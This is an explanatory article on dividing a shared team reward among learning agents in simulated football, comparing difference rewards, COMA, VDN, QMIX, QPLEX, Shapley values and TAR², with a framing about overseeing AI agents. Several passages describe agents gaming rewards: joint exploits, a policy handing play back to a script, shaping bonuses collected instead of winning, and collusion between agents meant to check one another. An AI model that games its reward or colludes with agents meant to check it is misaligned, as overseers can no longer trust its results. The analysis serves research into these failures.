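# Credit assignment and roles in simulated football teams, and what they mean for overseeing AI agents

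## What do simulated football environments ask of learning agents?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each member of a team, and each of that member's actions, contributed to a shared result. In artificial intelligence, it arises whenever several agents (programs that observe a situation and act on it) learn from one common score. Researchers have studied this problem in simulated football for almost thirty years. Two teams of software players meet on a virtual pitch, a goal counts for everyone on the side that scored it, and each player has to learn from that goal whether its own running, passing or waiting helped. The problem now also arises outside games, as companies set groups of language-model agents to work on shared tasks and the people in charge may see little more than the finished result.

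### One player

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Several times a second, a lone striker in a simulated game receives an *observation*, such as the positions of the ball and the nearest defender, and picks an *action*, such as a sprint or a shot. The striker then receives a *reward*, which is usually zero but is +1 when the ball goes in. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training changes the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

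How much reward an action led to depends on how the learner weighs a goal now against a goal later. Training maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number just under 1. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, the paper that introduced Google's football simulator, tried several values and settled on 0.993 for one of their learning algorithms. At ten decisions a second, that setting halves the worth of a goal for every ten seconds it lies in the future, and a goal 100 seconds away counts for less than a thousandth of a goal now. For another algorithm they chose 0.999, and there the same distant goal keeps more than a third of its worth. A change in the third decimal place can settle whether a patient build-up from the back earns anything at all.

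The *value function* V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that a player can expect from situation s onwards if it keeps to its policy. Suppose V is 0.10 before a pass and 0.25 after it. Although nobody has scored, r + γV(after) − V(before) is about 0.15, so training can reinforce the pass without waiting for a goal. But these values are estimates, and the learner has to build them from matches in which somebody eventually scored.

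### Two teams

With more players the model becomes a *Markov game*, which Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, set out for a football environment at the AI company DeepMind. At each step t the match is in a state sₜ, which covers every position and speed on the pitch. Player i observes some part or version of that state, chooses an action aₜⁱ and receives a reward rₜⁱ. The next state depends on the present state and on everybody's actions at once:

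P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ¹, …, aₜⁿ)

Each player still tries to maximise its own discounted sum. Under a *team reward*, all players on a side receive the same number, such as +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded, so teammates have the same interests, which conflict with the other team's. The list of actions in that formula can make it hard to assign credit. A striker's shot may go in because of the shot itself or because of something a teammate did at the same moment, and the striker may be unable to tell which from its own observations and rewards.

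Several training arrangements recur in this field. In *independent learning*, each agent learns from its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment, which keeps changing because the teammates are learning too. In *centralised training*, the learning algorithm uses all agents' information, although each agent may later act on its own observations. With *parameter sharing*, all players on a team use copies of the same neural network, but they can still behave differently because each copy receives a different observation. In *self-play*, agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves. *Population-based training* runs many agents at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones.

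Self-play and populations are partly a response to a weakness that Kurach and colleagues demonstrated. They trained an agent, A, against the scripted opponent supplied with their simulator (the *built-in bot*) until A won by an average of 4.25 goals. Then they froze A and trained a new agent, B, against it. B beat A by almost 12 goals a match, but its average goal difference against the original bot was −0.27. B had learned to exploit A's weaknesses but little else about football. Liu and colleagues found a related problem among their trained teams. Three teams formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which each won or drew 60 to 71% of its matches against the next, so a win rate against a single opponent is weak evidence of general skill.

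### Three families of environment

RoboCup is an annual international robotics competition that has included a league for simulated players since 1997. In this 2D league, a central server holds the true state of the match, sends each player noisy, partial sensor readings, and carries out commands such as dashing, turning and kicking. Every player is a separate program. According to RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Overview*, a command has to arrive within the right time interval, or cycle, so a slow program loses chances to act.

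Teammates can share only a little information at a time. Players can communicate only by broadcasting through the server, according to RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Soccer Client*. The default settings listed in RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Getting Started* cap a message at 10 bytes, about ten characters. A message carries 50 metres, and under the hearing limits that RoboCup Soccer Simulator documents, a player can hear only one teammate's message per cycle. Ten characters might hold a rough ball position or a code for a planned pass, but they are too few for a discussion of who should mark whom.

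The 2D league has shrunk from 36 teams in 1998 to nine in 2025, when the Japanese team HELIOS won its eighth title by beating YuShan 2–0. The league has otherwise changed little, and RoboCup's *Call for Participation* for 2026 kept the format of eleven players and an autonomous coach program on each side.

In the 3D league, whose first server dates from the end of 2003, the players are humanoid robots. Each program has to control its player's joints, and the player can fall over. In 2026 RoboCup moved this league to a more realistic simulator that uses the physics engine MuJoCo. A different humanoid, the T1, replaced the simulated Nao robots, and matches went from eleven a side to seven. Klaus Dorer, who leads Hochschule Offenburg's team Magma, said in the university's *Team Magma is heading to the RoboCup as one of the favorites* (2026) that the team's players had to relearn running, kicking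 and standing up.

Some of RoboCup's (2026) rules for the new league encourage teamwork. After a kick-off, a team cannot score until a second player from that team has touched the ball outside the centre circle, or an opponent has touched it. While an opponent is within 50 metres, an outfield player may not keep the ball at its feet for more than five seconds, or carry it a metre or more in that way. The pitch is 55 metres long, so an opponent is nearly always that close. No more than two players may stand in their own goal area, so a team cannot defend by filling the goalmouth with robots.

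Apollo3D won the 2026 final in Incheon, South Korea, beating Dionysus 6–2 after a 2–2 first half. Magma came third. According to Hochschule Offenburg's *Magma Reaches the World Championship Podium Once Again* (2026), Apollo3D was not quite as fast as Dionysus but fell much less often and kicked more precisely. FC Portugal, the reigning champion, finished sixth without a win or a goal, according to the university's *Magma is back on the World Championship podium*. In the first year of a new simulator, a collapse like that probably has more to do with how well the simulated robots move than with tactics.

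RoboCup results also need to be read with caution as evidence about learning, because people may have written part of a team's behaviour by hand. *The magmaOffenburg 2026 RoboCup 3D Simulation Team* (Benz, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes how Magma's players worked at a three-a-side tournament in October 2025. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning handled walking and getting up, while hand-written code decided what to do next, including a simple logic for who should go where. In a team built like this, most of the credit assignment problem never arises, because no learner has to discover its part in the team.

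Google Research Football, which dates from 2019, keeps the tactics of football but leaves out the robotics. The simulator resembles a commercial football video game, with fouls, cards, corners and offside, and the player chooses from 19 discrete actions: eight directions of movement, three kinds of pass, a shot, and commands such as sprint, dribble and slide. Players tire, and they differ in speed and accuracy, though both teams field the same set. Researchers can adjust the difficulty of the built-in bot, which changes how quickly it reacts. One six-core machine can simulate about 140 million steps a day, or some 47,000 full matches, which matters for methods that need hundreds of thousands of matches. Google released the code under an open licence, and the simulator is more a benchmark than a league, since researchers run it themselves and report goal differences.

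DeepMind's football environment, also from 2019, is the smallest of the three and treats the ball most physically. Liu and colleagues gave each player a spherical body with two fixed arms and a box for a head. A player has three continuous controls, which accelerate it forwards or backwards, turn it, and make it jump. There is no kick command, so a player must spin hard enough to hit the ball with an arm. Players pass through one another, so fouls cannot happen, and an automatic throw-in returns the ball when it leaves the pitch. DeepMind released this environment too. Its physics engine is MuJoCo, which RoboCup's 3D league adopted seven years later.

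| | RoboCup 2D | RoboCup 3D (2026) | Google Research Football | DeepMind MuJoCo football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players per side | 11, plus a coach program | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Match | 6,000 cycles of 0.1 s | Two halves of 5 minutes | 3,000 steps of 0.1 s | Up to 45 s; the first goal ends it |
| Actions | One main command per cycle | Motor commands for each joint | 19 discrete actions | 3 continuous controls, every 0.05 s |
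| Observations | Noisy, partial sensor readings | Joint and body sensors, position, orientation | Screen image, simplified map or 115 numbers | 93 numbers |
| Messages | 10 bytes, through the server | 10 bytes, through the server | No message action | No message action |
| Reward | None supplied; teams design their own | None supplied; teams design their own | +1 or −1 per goal, with an optional bonus | Match result, plus shaping rewards |
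| Source | RoboCup Soccer Simulator | RoboCup | Kurach and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |

### Why football is hard to learn

Goals are rare, and an untrained agent that acts at random almost never scores. To measure how much this hinders learning, Kurach and colleagues trained an algorithm called IMPALA for 500 million steps, the equivalent of about 167,000 matches, with goals as the only reward. It beat the easy version of the bot by about five goals but lost narrowly, on average, to the medium and hard versions.

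They then added a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for an intermediate event. The team received 0.1 the first time it had the ball in each of ten zones leading towards the opponent's goal, so the whole bonus was worth as much as one goal. With it, the same algorithm beat the hard bot by more than three goals. The bonus helped a different kind of algorithm, Ape-X DQN, less consistently: it did about one goal better against the hard bot and about one goal worse against the easy bot. A shaping reward also builds in its designer's opinion of how to play, in this case that a team should move the ball towards the opponent's goal.

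Matches are long as well. When a goal comes at step 2,400, the tackle that started the move may have happened a hundred steps earlier, among dozens of actions that made no difference. Credit assignment *over time* is the problem of working out which of one player's earlier actions deserve the reward, and a lone striker faces it too. Discounting and value functions are meant to deal with it.

Credit assignment *between agents* is a separate problem, and those tools don't solve it. In the earlier example, a pass raised the value from 0.10 to 0.25. In the same tenth of a second, a winger made a run that drew a defender away, a full-back jogged upfield to no purpose, and the goalkeeper stood still. If all of them learn from the team reward, each gets the same credit of 0.15. Even a perfect value function would not help, because it measures only the change in the team's prospects and doesn't identify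 which players caused it.

The number of players makes this worse. Only one player can have the ball, so in an eleven-a-side match at least ten members of each team are *off-ball players*, whose contribution is hard to see. If eleven players each choose an action at each of 3,000 steps, they make 33,000 choices in a match, and the team may get a single +1 to learn from. Liu and colleagues describe one way learning then goes wrong. Once one agent reaches a reasonable policy before its teammate does, the teammate's experiments mostly get in the way, so the shared reward discourages them. The teammate can end up as a *lazy agent*, one that contributes little because another agent already earns the reward.

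Not every football experiment tests credit assignment between agents. In the standard Google benchmark, the learner controls one player at a time, whichever has the ball when its team is attacking, and a script moves the other ten. The learner must still work out which of its earlier actions led to a goal, but it has almost no need to divide credit among agents. Kurach and colleagues varied the number of controlled players in a small drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, where the best possible score was 1. Controlling three players scored lower than controlling one after 5 million steps (0.26 against 0.38), but higher after 50 million (0.86 against 0.68). Because a single policy chose the actions for all three, the drill measured the effect of having more to decide, not whether separate learners can work out their shares of a common reward.

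### Roles, joint exploits and collusion

When players learn to work together, they often start to behave differently from one another. A *role* is a lasting or situation-dependent pattern of behaviour that differs between teammates and helps the team, such as defending while another player attacks. Two players who wander about in different ways have no roles if the difference doesn't help the team.

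Roles can come from the rules, from physical differences between players, or from training. RoboCup's rules create one role, since only the player with number 1 may act as goalkeeper. Its 3D teams may also mix two robot models, the T1 and the K1, and Google's players differ in speed and accuracy, so in both environments a division of labour could follow from those differences. DeepMind's players have the same body, controls and kind of observation, so any lasting difference between them has to come from training.

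Agents can also learn a *joint exploit*, which is coordinated behaviour that earns reward from an unintended flaw in the rules, the simulator or the opponent. A single learner can exploit a flaw too. An early version of Google's simulator had an action for switching control to another defender. Policies tended to use it to hand play back to the built-in script instead of learning to defend, and the developers removed the action. A joint exploit could arise if a designer gave a small reward for each completed pass. Two defenders could then pass the ball back and forth until full time, earning reward that neither could earn alone.

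The line between an exploit and a good tactic is blurry. Human teams study an opponent's habits and take advantage of them, and this is accepted as fair play. RoboCup forbids "unnatural behaviors that exploit weaknesses of the simulation" but gives no test for what is unnatural and leaves doubtful cases to the organising committee.

*Collusion* is a narrower term, meaning coordination for mutual gain between agents that are supposed to compete with or check one another. Teammates are supposed to cooperate, so their coordination is not collusion, even when it is close and hard for an outsider to follow. The two defenders who pass endlessly are therefore carrying out a joint exploit, not colluding. Sending messages between teammates outside the server would be cheating, because RoboCup bans it, but it still wouldn't be collusion.

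The word "collusion" fits once the agents' duties conflict. Two opponents in a round-robin group might play for a draw because one point each sends both to the next round. RoboCup also allows a volunteer from a third team to referee a match, and a referee who favoured one side in return for a later favour would be colluding with it. A cautious match or a lenient call could look harmless, but in these cases it would be collusion because somebody was relying on the two parties to act independently.

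## How can one team reward be divided among the players?

Three players attack. A passes to C, B makes a decoy run that draws a defender away, and C shoots. Suppose that a researcher has replayed this attack thousands of times with different players joining in, and so knows the chance of a goal, v, for every group:

| Who takes part | Chance of a goal |
|---|---|
| C alone | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.3 |
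| B and C | 0.1 |
| A, B and C | 0.6 |
| Any group without C | 0 |

A player who does not take part holds position. B's run adds nothing without A's pass, but with the pass it raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.6. Each action's value therefore depends on what the other players do, so there is more than one defensible way to divide the 0.6.

### The same reward for everyone

In the simplest arrangement, each player learns independently and receives the whole team reward. This requires no other information or simulation, and a bigger team takes more computation only because it has more learners.

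The team reward is a noisy measure of what each player contributed. Suppose all three players are still experimenting, and each joins in half the time. B and C may both join in, or only C, or only B, or neither, so when A passes, the average chance of a goal is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.225. When A holds, it is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.05. The pass adds 0.175 on average, and with enough attempts A could learn this from the team reward alone. But after any one pass, the chance may be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on what B and C do, and A may not see them.

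Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in a formula. The *advantage* of a set of actions is how much better it does than the team's average play. For player i it has two parts:

Adv = Advᵢ + Adv₋ᵢ

Only Advᵢ comes from player i's own contribution, while Adv₋ᵢ comes from everyone else's and acts as noise in player i's learning. If teammates' contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of this noise grows in proportion to the number of teammates. A player with ten teammates therefore needs roughly ten times as many matches as a player with one to learn the same thing equally well.

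*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which independent learners could not tell a teammate's exploration from chance, and failed on a problem with only two players and three actions each. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) notes that independent Q-learning, a common method of this kind, is not guaranteed to converge however long the players explore, though it is a surprisingly strong baseline in practice. A shared reward can still work. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained ten outfield players with one central value function and no explicit division of credit.

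A shared reward can also produce a lazy agent. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team in which one player has become the better scorer. Say the stronger player scores from 30% of its shots and the weaker one from 10%. If the weaker player shoots when the stronger one would have taken the chance, the team's expected reward drops from 0.3 to 0.1. The weaker player learns not to shoot. Without practice it doesn't improve, so not shooting remains the right choice.

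The credit in this example is correct, because with the players' present skills, the weaker player's shot lowers the team's reward by 0.2. A more accurate division of the reward would therefore discourage the shot just as much. Sunehag and colleagues found something similar in Fetch, a grid-world task in which two players carry objects back to a drop point. On a map with a single corridor, a lazy agent appeared even though the team used value decomposition, one of the methods for dividing credit. Sharing network weights between the two players removed the problem, presumably because each then benefited from the other's practice.

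### Difference rewards

A *difference reward* is the team's result minus the result it would have had if one player had done something else. If s is the situation, a the actions of all the players, and cᵢ a default action for player i, then

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, a with player i's action replaced by cᵢ)

With "hold position" as the default, the attack gives:

- A: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5
- B: 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3
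- C: 0.6 − 0 = 0.6

These add up to 1.4, although there is only 0.6 to share, because most of the 0.6 depends on several players at once and the method counts that part once for each of them. This makes difference rewards useless for splitting a bonus, but it does no harm in training. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the subtracted term does not depend on player i's own action. Any change of action that raises Dᵢ therefore also raises the team's reward. The subtraction also removes noise, since a goal that would have been scored anyway appears in both terms and cancels.

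The method needs a simulator that can return to the exact moment and continue with one action changed, or a learned estimate of what would have happened. Each player needs its own counterfactual run, so ten players need ten extra simulations for every moment examined. One run per player may not be enough. Lin and colleagues point out that in Google's simulator the same shot from the same situation can score or miss, so a difference of 0.3 shows up only after many replays. Foerster and colleagues could not replay moments this way in their own test case, the video game StarCraft, because researchers cannot reset the game to an arbitrary state.

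Someone also has to choose the default action, and that choice affects the reward. If A's default were a slightly worse pass that left a scoring chance of 0.5, A's difference reward would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which traces difference rewards to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001, uses the team's reward without the agent as the baseline. Removing an agent can give a different result from having it stand still, because a motionless goalkeeper may still block a shot.

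Difference rewards err in the opposite direction when players duplicate one another's work. If two defenders mark the same striker and either could stop the attack alone, each gets a difference reward of zero, even though the team would concede a goal if both left.

### COMA: comparing an action with the player's own habits

Foerster and colleagues designed COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) to avoid both the extra simulations and the default action. During centralised training, a network called the *critic* receives the whole situation and every player's action, and learns Q(s, a), the team's expected discounted reward after joint action a in situation s. The players' policies learn from the critic's estimates, and the players act without the critic after training.

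The credit for player i is

Advᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a with player i's action replaced by a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to player i, and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that it would have chosen each one. This sum is the *counterfactual baseline*: the average result if player i chose again in its usual way while its teammates did exactly what they did.

If A passes half the time, the baseline is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. A pass then earns 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25, and holding position earns −0.25. Once A has learned to pass nine times in ten, the baseline rises to 0.55, so passing earns only 0.05 and holding position earns −0.45. The shrinking credit for passing suits training, because learning slows down as the player gets it right. But it would be misleading as a record of who contributed, because a player who always makes the right pass gets no credit for it.

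The baseline does not bias learning either. A policy-gradient method multiplies each credit by ∇log πᵢ, the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The baseline b is the same whichever action player i takes, so its average effect is

b Σ πᵢ ∇log πᵢ = b ∇Σ πᵢ = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting it reduces the noise and leaves the average direction of learning alone.

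COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as input and returns one value for each action the player in question could take, which makes 19 values in Google's football simulator. A critic that listed a value for every joint action of ten outfield players would be impossible to build, because it would need 19¹⁰ values, or about six trillion. The input to COMA's critic grows in proportion to the number of players, and the critic has to run once for each player.

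COMA needs its critic to be accurate about actions that players rarely take, for which the critic has little data. It also learns from matches played with the current policies, so old matches are of little use. Researchers disagree about how far it can scale. Rashid and colleagues consider a fully central critic impractical for more than a handful of agents, whereas Foerster and colleagues found that the bottleneck was getting many agents to explore together, not the critic. However, the StarCraft teams in Foerster's experiments had at most five units, so they don't show whether the critic would be a bottleneck for a team of eleven.

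### Value decomposition: VDN, QMIX and QPLEX

Another approach is to learn a value for each player and combine these into a value for the team. In VDN, or value-decomposition networks, Sunehag and colleagues simply add them:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is what player i has observed so far. Each player's network assigns a value to every action available to that player. The learning algorithm adds up the values of the actions the players took and compares the total with a target y, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best joint action in the next situation. It then adjusts all the networks together to reduce the gap, without giving any network a reward of its own. In a match, each player takes its highest-valued action. Because the team value is a sum, these choices also maximise the total. Ten players with 19 actions each therefore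 need only 190 values, instead of one for each of about six trillion joint actions.

The split can be sensible. In Fetch, Sunehag and colleagues saw one player's value rise sharply just before that player delivered an object, even though the whole team received the reward.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out exactly what an additive method learns in one round of fitting. If the players choose independently and each can recognise the situation, then, apart from terms that cancel in the sum,

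Qᵢ(aᵢ) = (average of y when player i does aᵢ) − ((n − 1)/n) × (average of y overall)

In the three-player attack, with all eight combinations equally common, the overall average is 0.1375. VDN gives A 0.225 − 0.092 = 0.133 for passing and 0.05 − 0.092 = −0.042 for holding. The gap of 0.175 is the same average effect that A could eventually have learned from the noisy team reward. The gaps for B and C are 0.075 and 0.275. All three are positive, so every player correctly joins in. But VDN values the full attack at only 0.4, when the true chance is 0.6, because a sum of separate values can't represent the extra value of combining the pass and the run.

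How much this matters depends on the training data. If each player joins in nine times out of ten, the same formula gives the full attack 0.59, because the sum now fits best for the choices the team usually makes. Wang and colleagues proved that when the data is close to the team's current behaviour, additive Q-learning has at least one stable solution in which the team plays optimally. They also constructed a game, with two players and two situations, in which training on uniformly random data makes the estimates grow without limit.

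QMIX allows a more flexible combination. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) has a compact form of the rule:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every player

The team value never falls when one player's value rises. Rashid and colleagues enforce this rule with a *mixing network* whose weights cannot be negative. Other networks set these weights from the full state of the match, so a decoy run can count for more when a defender is close enough to follow it. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the non-negative weights preserve each player's ranking of its own actions while its teammates' actions stay fixed. The players can therefore choose separately, and the computation needed to find the best joint action grows only in proportion to the number of players.

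Joining the attack never lowers the chance of a goal, so QMIX can represent the example exactly. Let a, b and c be 1 for a player who joins in and 0 for one who holds. One suitable function is

f = 0.1c + 0.2ac + 0.3abc

which gives the right answer for all eight combinations. The slope of f with respect to a is 0.2c + 0.3bc, and it determines how strongly an error in the team value changes A's network. The slope is 0.5 when B and C both join in and 0 when C doesn't shoot, so A learns nothing from an attack in which its pass could not have mattered. With everyone involved, the three slopes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the same as the difference rewards. That match depends on scoring each player's choice as 0 or 1, however, and a QMIX network may settle on a different scale. Rashid and colleagues warn that the individual values are not estimates of any reward.

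The QMIX paper also uses a small example to show the benefit of QMIX's extra flexibility. One player first chooses whether both will play a safe game or a risky one. The safe game always gives a reward of 7. The risky game gives 8 if both players choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN estimated the best outcome of the risky game at about 6.5, so its players chose the safe game and received 7. QMIX estimated that outcome correctly, and its players received 8.

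QMIX fails when a player's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, as with two defenders who must cover different posts. It also has trouble when a player cannot see something that should reverse its ranking of two actions. The mixing network cannot correct that ranking, even though it receives information about the whole pitch.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, set out to keep only the requirement that the players' separate best choices form the team's best choice. They divide each player's value into Vᵢ, the value of its best action, and Advᵢ, which is zero for the best action and negative for a worse one. Then

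Q_tot = Σ Vᵢ + Σ λᵢ Advᵢ, with every λᵢ > 0

The weights λᵢ can change with the situation and with everyone's actions. They are always positive, so a worse choice by any player still lowers the total, but the size of the loss can vary.

In the three-player attack, the V terms add up to 0.6. Suppose each player's Adv for holding position is −1. If only A holds, the chance falls by 0.5, so λ for A must be 0.5. If only B holds, λ for B must be 0.3. When both hold, the loss is 0.5, less than the 0.8 from adding their separate losses, so the two weights must add up to 0.5. They might be 0.25 each, or 0.4 and 0.1, and nothing in the results favours one pair over the other. QPLEX can therefore get the team's value exactly right without settling how much credit each player deserves.

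The greater freedom matters when cooperation is risky. In one of Wang and colleagues' test games, two players earn 8 if both choose action 1 and lose 12 if only one does. Otherwise they earn 6 for matching choices and 0 for different ones. Pressing high up the pitch carries a similar risk, since it works if both players go but leaves a hole if only one does. Against a teammate who chooses at random, action 1 averages −5.3 and each of the others averages −2. QPLEX found the best outcome, but VDN and QMIX did not. A larger network for the weights learned this game faster, but Wang and colleagues found complex networks harder to train and used a small one for StarCraft tasks with 2 to 27 agents.

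### Shapley values

A *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the whole result and leaves nothing over. Imagine the players joining the attack one at a time, and credit each with the increase when it arrives. Then average over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
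| B, C, A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The averages add up to 0.6. In general, for a team N of n players,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over all groups that do not include player i. The two defenders who duplicate each other would get half the credit each, which is much more reasonable than zero.

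Shapley values are good for sharing out a fixed amount of praise or blame, but they can be a poor guide to what a player should do. Suppose B's run leaves a gap at the back that lowers the team's reward by 0.2. The run is still worth making, since it raises the reward from 0.3 to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. B's difference reward is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so learning from it would correctly encourage the run. B's Shapley value is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so a player who learned from it would not make the run.

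Calculating exact Shapley values requires a value for every group of players, and the number of groups doubles with each extra player. Ten players form 1,024 groups, so evaluating every group at each of the 3,000 steps of a match in Google's simulator takes about three million evaluations. *TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) describes exact Shapley values as intractable in large systems and warns that approximations can miss subtle interactions between agents. The usual approximation is to sample groups at random, which still requires a default for what the players outside each group do.

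| Method | A | B | C | Sum | Work for one moment with ten players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same team reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | None beyond the match itself |
| Difference rewards | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 10 extra simulations, more if chance matters |
| COMA, if each joins in half the time | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10 runs of the critic |
| VDN, gap between joining in and holding | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.525 | 10 values to add |
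| Shapley values | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1,024 groups, or a sample of them |

### When extra rewards are safe

With most shaping rewards, players may learn to collect the reward instead of winning. One form of shaping avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a *potential* Φ(s), such as a higher number the closer the ball is to the opponent's goal, and pays out the change:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

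where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Over a match of T steps the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the final whistle, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the match started and not on what the players did. Every policy gets the same extra amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

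Two defenders who pass the ball back and forth gain nothing under this scheme. If the potential is 0.2 at one defender's feet and 0.3 at the other's, the forward pass earns 0.1 and the return pass loses 0.1, assuming no discounting. In Google's simulator, by contrast, a team keeps its 0.1 bonus for reaching a new zone even if it loses the ball a second later, so a policy that reaches many zones but seldom scores can earn more total reward than one that scores more often.

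Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier theorem about games with several players. If each player's shaping reward has the potential form, with its own potential, the game keeps the same *Nash equilibria*, meaning combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Any other form of shaping reward may change the equilibria of some game.

This guarantees less for a team than for a single player, because a team can have both good and bad equilibria. In the game with payoffs of 8 and −12, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose action 1, but also for both to choose action 2 for a payoff of 6, since neither gains by switching alone. Potential-based shaping preserves both equilibria, but it may change which one the players reach. It also doesn't divide credit between players if they all have the same potential, because they then all receive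 the same bonus.

### TAR²: dividing a final reward over players and time

Sometimes the only reward arrives at the end. A method then has to work out which moments mattered as well as which players did. The simplest answer is to spread the result evenly over all steps and players. TAR², short for temporal-agent reward redistribution, learns an uneven split. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues give player i at step t the reward

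rᵢ,ₜ = (player i's weight at step t) × (weight of step t) × R

where R is the final team reward. The weights of the steps add up to 1, and so do the players' weights within each step. The shares therefore add up to R.

Suppose the three-player attack ends in a goal, so R = 1, and takes three steps: the pass, the run and the shot. The model might assign weights like these, which are invented for illustration:

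| Step | Weight of step | A's weight | B's weight | C's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Run | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Shot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A receives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the pass and 0.31 in all. B's total is 0.22 and C's is 0.47.

To find the weights, TAR² trains a separate network on recorded matches. The network uses *attention*, a mechanism that learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another, first across time steps and then across players. For the players, it estimates Shapley-style contributions by sampling groups. The network receives information about how the match ended, so the weight it gives an early pass can depend on the result. It is also trained to predict every player's action at every step. Kapoor and colleagues found that learning became slower or less stable when they removed the action prediction, the information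 about the ending or the rule that shares add up to R. In three Google football drills, the full version of TAR² did better than rival ways of redistributing rewards.

The network needs a collection of complete matches with every player's observations and actions, but it doesn't need a simulator that can rewind a match. The number of shares is the number of players times the number of steps, or 30,000 for ten players in a full Google match. Attention across time requires more computation, because the usual form compares each step with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with roughly the square of the match's length.

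The training target is also weak, because it penalises the network only when the predicted shares fail to add up to R and does not check any individual share. A network that has access to the final score could meet this target by dividing R evenly. Only the design of the network can make the individual shares meaningful. Every share is also a positive fraction of R, so even a terrible back-pass gets a little credit in a match with a positive result.

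Kapoor and colleagues argue that TAR² preserves the best policies because it is a case of potential-based shaping, but the theorem about such shaping does not seem to cover it. A potential-based bonus depends only on one situation and the next, and the bonuses add up to the same total whatever the players do. A player's TAR² share depends on its history, its action and the end of the match, and the player's total can change with its behaviour.

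Rewarding players according to their share of the credit could lead them to make choices that hurt the team. Suppose a striker can shoot alone, with a 0.5 chance of a goal and 90% of the credit, or pass to a teammate, with a 0.6 chance and half the credit. In the version that Kapoor and colleagues analyse, each player's share is added to the team reward, so shooting is worth 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 to the striker and passing is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90. The striker therefore shoots, and the team scores less often. They recognise the same danger in a simpler scheme that rewards each player for its own contribution, which they say can encourage greed. Fixed shares would avoid the problem, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy gets the most reward, but they wouldn't show which actions helped.

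## Which ways of dividing credit win matches?

The table for the three-player attack gave exact chances. Real learners have to estimate such chances from matches while their teammates keep changing, so a method that divides credit neatly in theory may still lose. Researchers first tested this in RoboCup's 2D simulator, on games much smaller than a full match.

### Keepaway and half field offense

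In *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway*, Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann (2005) turned a common training drill into a learning problem. In the basic version, three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers inside a small square. The drill ends when the takers win the ball or it leaves the square. The keeper with the ball uses 13 distances and angles to decide whether to hold it or pass to one of two teammates. Its reward is the time until it next has to choose or the drill ends.

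This reward gives a passer credit for what its teammates do next, without any formula for dividing a team score. If a keeper passes four seconds into the drill and gets the ball back at nine seconds, the pass earns 5. If a taker intercepts the pass after one second, the pass earns 1. Each keeper learned separately, and the learned policies clearly outperformed a range of benchmark policies. However, hand-written code moved the keepers who didn't have the ball, so no keeper had to learn to find space.

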